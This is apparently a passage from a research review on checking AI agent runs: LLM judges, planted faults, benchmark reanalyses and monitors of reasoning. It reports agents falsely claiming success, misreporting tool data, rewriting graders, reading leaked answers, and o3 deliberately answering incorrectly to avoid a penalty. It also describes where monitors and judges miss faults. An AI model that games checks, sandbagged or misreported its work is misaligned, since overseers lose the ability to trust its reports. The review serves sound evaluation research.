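| Clean runs flagged | 0 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

On the first four faults, the reply judge received identical text for the faulty run and its original, so its zeros were guaranteed. They test the measurement. The step judge's +1.00 is a real finding, because a model can receive the evidence and still overlook it.

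The fixed rules miss two kinds of fault. A second lookup of the order breaks none of the eight rules, because none requires the agent to read the policy. Faults in the reply's text also go unnoticed, because none checks the text. The stricter rule on the exact order of steps catches the second lookup, but it also flags many runs by a real agent that the standard rules pass.

The language models also did poorly at catching the invented promise, even though both judges could read it and the step judge had the evidence to refute it. The promise was one of four false sentences: a replacement is on its way, the agent has cancelled a linked subscription, the customer has received a €10 voucher, or a courier will call tomorrow. The step judge flagged the voucher in all 8 runs where it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. Its score of +0.18 therefore mostly reflects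 how often the voucher sentence happened to come up. In the 41 explanations it wrote for the runs it missed, the step judge mentioned the reply in 39 and named the invented content but accepted it in 11. The reply judge flagged only the version with the promise in 10 pairs and only the version without it in 2, which gives (10 − 2) / 50 = +0.16.

Llama 3.1 flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and its paired discrimination was about −0.01. It still named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct detections, so the steps it named were informative even though its verdicts didn't separate faulty runs from clean ones. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so the excessive flagging could be due to the model's size or the prompt.

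Even the 14B step judge was worse at naming faults than at finding them. It detected 257 of the 300 faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of those. For example, it found all 50 invented product codes but labelled 35 of them as wrong-tool faults. The labels overlap, so some of these errors are arguable, but a company that routes cases by fault type would send many to the wrong team.

### Why recall alone misleads

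The reply judge can't detect a skipped eligibility check or a lookup made with the wrong tool. It still flagged 37 of the 50 runs with the skipped check, a recall of 74%, and 17 of the 50 runs with the wrong tool, or 34%. Someone who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that the judge is fairly good at noticing skipped checks and poor at noticing wrong lookups.

The difference comes from which cases contained the faults. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only in cases that end in a refund, so Mohammadi planted 25 of these faults in full-price refunds and 25 in refunds with a restocking fee. The judge often flagged clean runs of both kinds, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a fee. At those rates, it would flag about 19 of the first 25 faulty runs and 15 of the second 25 even if it couldn't detect the fault. That is 34 of 50, or 68%,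 which is close to the actual 74%.

The wrong-tool fault appeared in all six scenarios. The judge flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else, which brought its average across all clean runs down to 33%. It flagged 34% of the runs with the wrong tool.

Comparing each faulty run with its clean original removes this distortion. Mohammadi had the judge's verdicts on both runs for 34 of the 50 skipped checks, and the two verdicts matched in all 34 pairs.

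Sorting faults by the damage they do doesn't solve the problem. The reply judge flagged 84% of the runs in which the fault spoiled the end state and 45% of the runs in which it didn't. This gap doesn't show that the judge is better at catching serious faults, because 55 of its 105 flags in the first group were on faults that left no sign in the reply. With pairing, the two figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and both come entirely from the early stops and the invented promises.

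Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to faults. In October, Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software. The reply judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. A team that tracked only recall would have thought its check had got much worse.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

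The reply judge and the step judge differ in how much they see and in their instructions. To separate the two effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then ran all four combinations of view and instructions on the 14B model. The table shows paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
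| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The −0.01 comes from a single pair with identical input but different verdicts, which Mohammadi attributes to slight randomness in the serving software. Asking a judge to check step by step doesn't help when the judge isn't given the steps.

When the judge can see the agent's steps, its instructions affect which faults it reports. In the lower left cell, the judge had the full trace but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged all 100 skipped checks and wrong amounts, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The narrower instruction led it to miss faults in the policy lookup but none in the refund itself.

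On the 100 faults that change the reply, showing the judge the trace made no measurable difference. When instructed to check each step, the judge scored +0.53 with the trace and +0.49 without it. Seeing the trace improved detection of faults that showed only there, but it did not lead the judge to check the reply's claims against the trace.

### The same design with health records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri used the same design for agents that look up test results and place medical orders on a simulated records server. Of the 193 clean originals, 137 came from real language-model agents and 56 from scripts. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient, and tested six openly available models as judges.

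Each judge had four views. The table shows the average scores when the judges had to check every step, separated by whether the fault changed the agent's final answer.

| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
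| The same, plus what the tools returned | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

This confirms the zero for judges that see only the answer. It also shows that much of a trace's value lies in the tool results. When judges saw only the tool calls, they still flagged 39% of sound runs, because they could see that an agent had ordered potassium but not the test result that justified it. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve performance overall, and it lowered the score on misreported test results by 0.18.

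With the full trace, the six judges averaged +0.75 over all faults and the best two reached +0.81, below the perfect score from the refund desk. As a control, Ghafouri made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of the fields in a request. These barely changed the verdicts, so the judges were not just reacting to signs of editing.

Skipped laboratory checks are another case in which recall overstates how well the judges detect a fault. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped check, but Ghafouri reports paired discrimination of at most 0.74 for the group of faults that includes this one. The judges must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of the same runs with the check in place.

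Ghafouri also compared the judges with two programs. One was the benchmark's grader, which checks answers and submitted orders against a reference and so works as an output check. The other was a set of rules applied to the trace. The table shows the share of faults each one caught.

| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rules on the trace | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
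| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported test result | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 91% | 71% | 87% |

Each fault was caught by at least one of the three methods. The grader had the highest total, but it needs a reference answer, which a hospital wouldn't have for a live patient. The rules and the majority vote of the judges don't need one, and together they caught 97% of the faults. The dozen or so faults that both missed must all be misreported test results, because for each of the other seven fault types, one of the two methods caught every case. Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less than adding the rules. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only from +0.81, for the best single judge, to about +0.85, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes.

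These totals don't measure how often the rules raise false alarms. Ghafouri accepted a run as a clean original only if it passed the rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on those runs. The fixed rules at the refund desk could not raise one either, because Mohammadi's script had to satisfy all eight.

### Checking a reply one claim at a time

In both experiments, the judges were worst at comparing what the agent said with what the tools had returned. Part of the problem seems to be that judges don't always flag the errors they find. Ghafouri looked at 40 verdicts that passed a run with a misreported value, and in nine of them the judge's explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the record.

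*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on clinical notes that a program writes from a recorded consultation. The study used 500 pairs of notes, with one error in one note of each pair. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which differs from the paired discrimination used above. Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not make detection good enough to use. Writing the task as a list of specific comparisons may help.

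It helped to list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. Having a list may also be why Mohammadi's step judge found every skipped eligibility check. Its prompt included the procedure as a numbered list, so the judge could check for each step. It had no such list for the claims in the reply, and Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply against the evidence.

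*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier, Sauron, that does make this comparison. Sauron grades a run against a list of criteria for the task. One model searches the trace and the end state and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step retrieves the source and tests the claim against it, and the system accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saved a report with an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data in the trace gave $1,832.48.

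They tested Sauron on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs from personal-assistant tasks, with 13 families of fault that included fabricated claims and mismatches between the trace and the end state. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Two competing verifiers did worse even with the full trace, which again suggests that access to the evidence isn't enough. But most of the team works for Scale AI, and they were testing their own tool on faults they had planted, so an independent test would be more convincing.

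### Weaker results on open-ended research

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from a planted-fault test. The test used runs by research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A language model introduced one small, plausible error into each run, and two human annotators confirmed it. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then scored the quality of the original and altered versions.

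The best judge on reasoning errors rated the original higher in 45.7% of pairs. A different model was best on tool-use errors, at 54.5%. These figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave every run 4 out of 5 would score 0%, and some of the smaller models did score 0% on reasoning errors.

The tasks are a likelier explanation than weak judges for the gap between these results and Mohammadi's +1.00, since some of these judges are far stronger than a 14B model from 2024. A refund takes about six steps and has a written procedure, so a judge can find faults by checking the run against that procedure. Research on an open question has no such procedure. The judges also had to give each long run a single score, which one bad step may not change. When Wang, He and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score individual steps instead, using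 the same criteria, the share of research-process errors it detected rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) planted violations of company guidelines in customer-service dialogues. Even with written rules to judge by, leading models penalised too many compliant turns and missed too many violations, mainly because they misjudged when a guideline applied. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this kind of data matched or beat them, and also worked in areas it had not been trained on. So the failure of Llama 3.1 at the refund desk was not necessarily due to its size.

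### From planted faults to an agent's own mistakes

Mohammadi's numbers come from one simulated shop and two small models that ran on a single workstation. Each faulty run has one wrong step and is otherwise perfect, whereas real agents often make one mistake that leads to several more. Real agents also write their replies after the mistake. In 75 of the planted faults, the agent refunded the order total but the reply still gave the smaller, authorised amount. When a real model drove the agent, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had refunded.

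Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself, and the fixed rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same version of the test. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if the case were resolved. The planted early stops all used the same holding message, which makes an unfinished case much easier to spot.

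The step judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. The reply judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47. Recall minus false-alarm rate is about 38 points for the step judge and 46 for the reply judge, so the step judge loses the large lead it had on planted faults. This shows that the mix of faults largely decides which check performs better. In the planted set, too, the reply judge did best on early stops, which change the reply. With only 13 faulty runs, the results don't show that the reply judge is better. The same model also ran the agent and judged it, and the rules that supplied the labels can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, so some of the 47 may have been faulty too.

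The planted faults were also familiar to the judges. Mohammadi's prompt described all six types, and its example of a wrong tool was exactly the fault in the test, where the agent looks up an order a second time instead of the refund policy. The +1.00 therefore measures how well a model recognises a fault it has just been told about. A description doesn't guarantee detection, since the judge missed most of the unsupported claims even though the prompt described them too. But an attacker with a new trick would not supply a description at all. All six faults also change the trace, so none of them is a doubly normal failure.

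## Benchmark runs examined a second time

Planted faults show which mistakes a check can catch, but not how often agents make them. Finished benchmark runs can help measure that, because the agents made these mistakes themselves. An output check has already passed or failed each run, and researchers who still have the traces can read them. But nobody knows in advance which runs are faulty, and the reported rates depend heavily on what the person reading the traces counts as a fault.

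### Customer-service runs that passed

Cao and colleagues reread runs from the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, compares the company's policy, the data the tools returned, the agent's actions and its messages to the customer. It has four main tests.

| Test | What it compares | A violation in an airline run that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | The agent changes a flight's destination, which the policy forbids. |
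| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | The agent tells a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist. |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does and what it does | The customer agrees to a transfer to a human, and the agent never makes the transfer. |
| Data faithfulness | What the tools returned and what the agent reports | The agent quotes a total of $282 when the tool results imply $542. |

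Two more tests check whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A run that passes τ-bench's own check is a clean success if it also passes all six tests, and a corrupt success if it fails any of them.

The team ran three models, with four attempts at each task. One of the three, GPT-5, also served as the judge, for which it received the policy, the task's reference solution and the full transcript. The last column below is the share of reported successes that failed at least one of the six tests.

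| Model | Domain | Reported success rate | Rate after the six tests | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The tests also change how models rank. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the reported rate but lower on the stricter one. Reliability falls even further. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to be free of violations.

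In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looks up her profile, which lists her membership as "regular", but then hands the case to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The colleague might well pay her because of that note. The benchmark checks only that the agent looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the run passes.

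These rates depend on GPT-5's judgement. To check it, the team read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with 124 of them, or about 95%. Some of the mistakes were about wording, such as "forfeited" versus "non-refundable", and others attributed the simulator's actions to the agent. A flag is therefore usually right, but the team didn't review the successes that the judge had passed, so we don't know how many violations the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5's own runs. If the judge was lenient towards them, the true corrupt share is higher than 27%.

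The rate of corrupt success also depends on which errors count. A company that cares only about forbidden actions would find a much lower rate in the same runs, because policy-compliance errors appear in only 50 of the 131 flagged runs, and some of those are improper offers that the agent never carried out. In the other 81, the agent misstated a rule or a figure, failed to do something it had promised, or ignored the customer's wishes. These errors can still be serious. For example, Kimi told one customer that a connecting flight left at 5 pm when the tool had returned 23:00, though it then booked the right flight.

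### Coding runs that passed by luck

Unlike a customer-service agent, a programmer fixing a bug usually has no written policy to follow, and there may be several good ways to fix it. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each run with other successful runs of the same task. The runs came from the coding agent OpenHands, using eight different models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports where a fix passes if the project's tests pass.

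They built the reference for each task in three steps:

1. Fixed rules label every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file counts as exploration at first, but as verification once the agent has edited that file.
2. A program merges five passing runs into a graph, always leaving out the run it is about to score. Runs that start with equivalent steps share a path, and the graph branches where they diverge. Two searches for the same text with different tools count as equivalent, as do two readings of a file that overlap by at least 30%.
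3. The program compares the new run with the graph and gives it a score from 0 to 100.

With each ingredient scaled from 0 to 100, the score is

The score is a weighted sum of coverage (0.25), coherence (0.25), stage completeness (0.18), workflow similarity (0.12), alignment (0.10) and outcome (0.10).

Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching path that appear in the run. Coherence is higher when a run moves from exploration through implementation to verification, and lower when it backtracks or blindly repeats steps. The next two components compare the types of step and their order with the reference, and alignment compares the steps themselves. Outcome is 100 for every passing run, so it adds ten points to each one's score.

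A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

The scoring doesn't use a language model, so these results don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they do depend on the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot set of 278 runs, where a cutoff of 46.4 on a related score best separated passing runs from failing ones. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to the score above, which has different components. Nobody calibrated the cutoff against human judgments of which runs were lucky.

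In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent kept trying until something worked. Another 19 were short and unverified, and in five the agent explored far too much. In one of those five, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and ran the tests successfully by step 43, then reread directories for 57 more steps. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens.

The study classes the fixes in another 41 passes as incomplete. These passes matter most for output checks, because if a fix is only partial, the project's tests were too weak and the pass was wrong. However, the study based this classification on signals such as low coverage of the reference, not on stronger tests of the code.

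The remaining 15 runs, which Sahoo and colleagues call "divergent but valid", look more like mistakes by the method. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, confirmed it, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored only 37 because it had taken a different route from the reference runs. Leaving out these 15 lowers the rate of Lucky Passes to 9.4%. When the team rebuilt the references from another draw of passing runs, excluding those by the model under test, the rate was 8.3%. The estimate is fairly stable under these changes, although none of them tests the cutoff.

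Any passing run, even a lucky one, can become part of a reference. Removing Lucky Passes from the rebuilt references raised the rate only from 8.3% to 9.2%, but the same weakness could do more harm under attack. If a hijacked run passed the project's tests, it could enter the reference, and the trace check would then treat the attacker's steps as normal and miss the attack, as the output check had.

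### Which violations matter

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn the agent's own instructions into a list of checkable rules and to predict a plan for each task. Further calls to the model grade the run against each group of rules. The overall score is a weighted average of the grades, but it can't exceed the lowest grade in any group marked critical.

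In one airline benchmark run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helps a customer with seven reservations who suspects that she has booked some flights twice. The agent finds the conflicts, asks which flights to cancel, and cancels the two she names. The run earns the full benchmark reward of 1.0, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100.

The score of 85 comes from four subjective comments, which the agent's instructions forbid, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex also found four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the instructions also forbid. The agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, a step required by the plan that the model had predicted for the task. This omission is the most likely of these failures to hurt a customer, since a cancellation can fail silently, but it did not determine the score.

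Of 58 Claude runs with full reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. The most common violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, rarely harms anyone. It happened 449 times and affected 128 of the 140 Claude runs in the study. The model o4-mini never did this, but it skipped a required identity check seven times, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did. A simple count of violations would make o4-mini look safer than Claude, though most companies would worry more about the skipped identity checks.

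Evaluators can judge a violation by imagining the same habit in a slightly different case. An agent that skips the eligibility check pays the right refund to an eligible customer but the wrong one to an ineligible customer. An agent that adds $248 and $259 without the calculator its instructions require correctly gets $507, but will eventually get a sum wrong. A violation such as complimenting an itinerary would remain harmless. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed if the set-up changed slightly.

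Neither AgentPex nor Cao and colleagues' six tests sort violations in this way. The six tests treat every violation as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop reading alerts if trivial ones arrive alongside serious ones, and that overlapping rules can penalise the same mistake twice. Their scores come from a single pass by a small model, GPT-5 mini, and they did not measure how much the scores would change on a second pass. People checked 13 of the model's flags and found all 13 correct, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-flag rate of 10% or even 20%.

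### Benchmark scores that are too high or too low

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs and collected similar findings from other evaluators. They group the problems by what someone wants to conclude from a score. The score may be an inaccurate measure of what the agent can do, the agent's ability may not carry over to real use, or a capable agent may act unsafely while doing the task.

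In several of the cases, agents looked up the answer. Some agents in security exercises, which require breaking into a system to find a secret string, found the string in a blog post. Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online. Coding agents read the finished fix in the project's version history, and agents asked to reproduce a figure read the result in a text file without running the analysis. In all these cases the answer is right and passes the output check, but the score overstates the agent's ability.

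Other agents altered the grader to report success whatever they had done, which defeats the output check. A trace check can reveal the edit, as can comparing the grader with an untouched copy. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators who find such behaviour to first count how often it occurs in passing and in failing runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it didn't inflate the score much.

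Traces can also show that a score is too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an overly strict tolerance for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's score. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks.

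The most detailed case is the airline half of τ-bench. Kirgis and colleagues looked across 13 models for tasks that almost no agent could do and tasks that the more capable models failed more often. They then used two language models to judge from the traces whether each run deserved a pass, and checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had reference answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

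The usual measure of reliability here is the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times in a row. Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share from 20.8% to 40.0%. For both figures to hold, the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%, which is consistent with tasks that are impossible as written. But the search started from tasks with very low success rates, so removing the tasks it found was bound to raise the average. Kirgis and colleagues later discovered that another team had already found many of the same errors, which makes it more likely that the errors are real.

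Cao and colleagues describe a run in which a benchmark error turned a failure into a pass. A customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refuses and offers her a new booking on another day. She accepts, but the program playing the customer ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent has no chance to make the booking. The run passes because the database has not changed, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

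A correct score can still be a poor guide to real use. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable on the tasks that remained after the corrections. But in the 13 of those tasks where the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Failed runs that claim success

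Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines agents that fail but report success. Its main data are 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that includes telecom support. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. Advani counted 616 of these as false successes and 753 as honest failures, in which the agent admitted it could not finish or handed the case to a person. The other 361 were unclear. False successes made up about 6% of all runs and 36% of failures.

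False success made up from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the airline and retail domains, where only the agent can change the system, it made up 45% to 48% of failures. In telecom it made up only 3%, or 15 runs out of 442. The simulated customer in telecom can also inspect and change the state, for example on a phone that won't connect, so it can easily contradict a false claim that the problem is solved.

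This suggests that independent verification prevents false claims, but the evidence comes from one domain that differs from the other two in many ways, and Advani makes no causal claim. Unclear messages can't explain the gap. They made up 18% of the telecom failures, so even if all of them contained false claims, the share of false success there would reach only 21%.

Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The count covers only the two agent designs that sometimes report failure. Advani excluded two others because they write "success" whenever they finish.

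### Why the state check is right by construction

Advani labelled a τ²-bench run a false success if the benchmark's state check had failed it and its last message matched a list of confident phrases, such as "successfully" or "has been", without matching a list of refusals. The state check therefore catches every false success by definition. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase rules on 91.5% of them.

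The rules don't test whether the action in the message took place. An agent that writes "your refund has been processed" gets the same label whether it sent the refund to the wrong card or sent no refund. Any mistake in the benchmark's target state also carries over to the label. If GPT-5 had been able to book the new flight for the customer with the family emergency, it would have confirmed the booking truthfully, and the run would have counted as a false success under these rules. Kirgis and colleagues found such errors in τ-bench, and it is unknown how many of Advani's labels have the same problem.

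The state check also relies on a reference answer, which a real shop wouldn't have. But if the agent says it has refunded €108, a program can still look for that refund in the database without knowing whether the customer was owed one. Advani recommends narrower, direct comparisons like this where the stakes are high.

### What misled the judges

Advani gave 295 of the τ²-bench runs to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The prompt had five versions, including some that removed the agent's last message, removed all of the agent's text, or told the model to go through the run turn by turn. The best result was an AUROC of 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the last message removed. That model scored 0.63 when given the task's specification, including the list of expected actions.

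Part of the explanation is that confident endings misled the judges. Advani tested this by comparing false successes with honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so a judge that recognised this would rate them alike and score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually rated an agent that admitted a problem as less successful than one that hid it.

Confident endings can't fully explain the judges' poor results. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing everything the agent had written gave 0.61. The judges still did poorly when they saw only the customer's requests and the tools' output. In many of these runs, each tool call may have worked as intended while the agent chose a wrong detail or left out a step. A judge can detect such errors only by working out the correct result.

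The AppWorld results are weaker evidence than they seem for Advani's conclusion that judges mistake a long series of calls for a finished task. The best judge scored 0.54, but a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. The test consisted of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was "no" every time.

### How simple word counts did better

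Advani also trained small statistical detectors on the labelled runs. They count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. On tasks not in the training data, they separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A detector takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

Some of this lead may come from the mix of domains. Telecom runs made up 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a detector that only recognised telecom would score about 0.71 on the full set of runs. The mix can't explain the whole lead, because the detector still scored 0.83 on the runs given to the judges, which Advani balanced across domains.

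Another worry is that the detectors learned the phrases Advani used to define the label. A detector trained without the last message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone (0.92 against 0.93), so the rest of the run also contains useful signs. In that comparison, however, runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data, which makes detection easier.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These two figures aren't comparable, because the two test sets contain very different shares of faulty runs. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. With the reported precision of 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge, it is about 7% for the detector's test set and 45% for the judge's. When 45% of runs are faulty, flagging 10% of them can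 find at most 22% of the faults, however good the judge is. The AUROC figures don't depend on the share of faulty runs.

The detectors' main weakness is that they need examples. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. One of them rose to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A developer can collect such examples for a familiar failure in a new domain, but not for a new attack. The AppWorld detectors reached 0.95, but they too only separated false claims from honest ones among failed runs.

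### Why judges did so much better on planted faults

Judges with the full trace caught most of the planted faults at Mohammadi's refund desk and in the health-record test, but much stronger models than Mohammadi's barely beat guessing in Advani's test. For a check that only says yes or no, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between recall and false-alarm rate, so an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a difference of 28 points. When Mohammadi's judge read runs containing a real model's own mistakes, the difference was 38 points, or an AUROC of 0.69. Much of the gap between the planted-fault results and Advani's therefore appears when a model's own mistakes replace planted ones, even at the same desk with the same judge.

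Natural failures are harder to see than planted faults because the agent builds on its own mistake. An agent that misreads a price uses the wrong price in its later calls and messages, so the rest of the run is consistent with the error, whereas a planted fault may contradict the steps around it.

The mix of faults also differs. Judges with a trace easily catch skipped checks, but these often leave the final state correct, so the run can't be a false success. Advani's set contains only runs that went wrong and ended with a confident claim of success. Judges had difficulty with such claims in the planted tests too.

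The length of the runs probably adds to the difficulty. A refund at Mohammadi's desk takes about six steps, while the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues studied averaged 23 to 28 turns.

Finally, the judges answered different questions. Mohammadi's judge checked each step against a numbered procedure, while Advani's judges decided whether the task was complete. One of Advani's prompts included a checklist, but it asked whether the agent had made all the required calls without listing them. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the policy, the reference solution and a set of specific tests, and about 95% of its flags on airline runs were correct. That supports asking narrow questions, although it doesn't measure the judge's recall. The result with the full task specification is evidence against it, since the list of expected actions did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these studies changed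 one factor at a time on the same runs, so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a check flags a long run, someone still has to find the mistake. Advani notes that existing tools for finding it, such as AgenTracer and AgentDebug, start from a run known to have failed. They can't help with a false success until another check exposes it.

Often no single step is at fault. In the run with the false Gold member, the agent offered the customer a Gold member's compensation at turn 2, before it had looked her up. At turn 6 the tool returned "regular". At turn 13 the agent explained the compensation policy without correcting her, and at turn 15 it wrote the misleading note. Cao and colleagues place the violation at turn 15 because the note contradicts the result from turn 6, but a developer who wanted to prevent the mistake might reasonably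 start at turn 2. The note looks normal on its own, so a judge that reads one step at a time would miss the contradiction.

Sahoo and colleagues' tool identifies where a run leaves the paths that successful runs have taken. It can do this for very long runs without a language model, but leaving those paths is not necessarily a mistake, as the valid runs among the Lucky Passes show. Of the failing runs, 55% scored at least 40, and the team interprets such scores as a sign that the agent had a reasonable plan but made a local error. This cutoff was also a choice, and the team doesn't report whether those runs would have succeeded if the local error had been repaired.

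Kirgis and colleagues are optimistic that language models can read traces well, because looking for one specific behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. Results so far are mixed. The models Zhu and Pu tested differed widely in how often they found the origin of a planted error, and on long research runs GPT-5.4 missed more than two in five process errors even when it scored each step separately. Researchers had planted the errors in both experiments, so there was an agreed answer. In a run with no planted error, like the Gold member's, two careful readers could reasonably pick different turns as the origin of the failure.

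## Experiments with monitors that read the model's reasoning

In Ghafouri's tests with health records, judges that already had the agent's tool calls and results did no better overall when they also saw its written reasoning. The planted faults were wrong actions, such as a dose ten times too high, which are visible in the tool calls. Reasoning should matter more when the actions look normal and only the purpose behind them is wrong.

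These experiments use monitors, which are language models that read an agent's runs and flag misbehaviour. An action-only monitor gets the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. A reasoning-only monitor gets the chain of thought, which is the text the agent's model writes before it acts or answers. A full-trace monitor gets both. All three also get the original request.

### Failures that need the reasoning

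A model is sandbagging when it gets something wrong on purpose, for example to seem less capable than it is. To a monitor that sees only actions, the wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. Kirgis and colleagues quote a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that performing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". If a model plans to answer dishonestly but then answers honestly, the plan is even harder to catch from its actions, because they contain nothing wrong.

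Planned cheating is sometimes visible in an agent's actions. If an agent rewrites a test file, a monitor can see the edit but may not be able to tell whether the agent was repairing the test or disabling it. A failed attempt is easier to overlook. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into metadata and didn't find it. The attempt therefore didn't inflate its score, and such a search can look like ordinary exploration.

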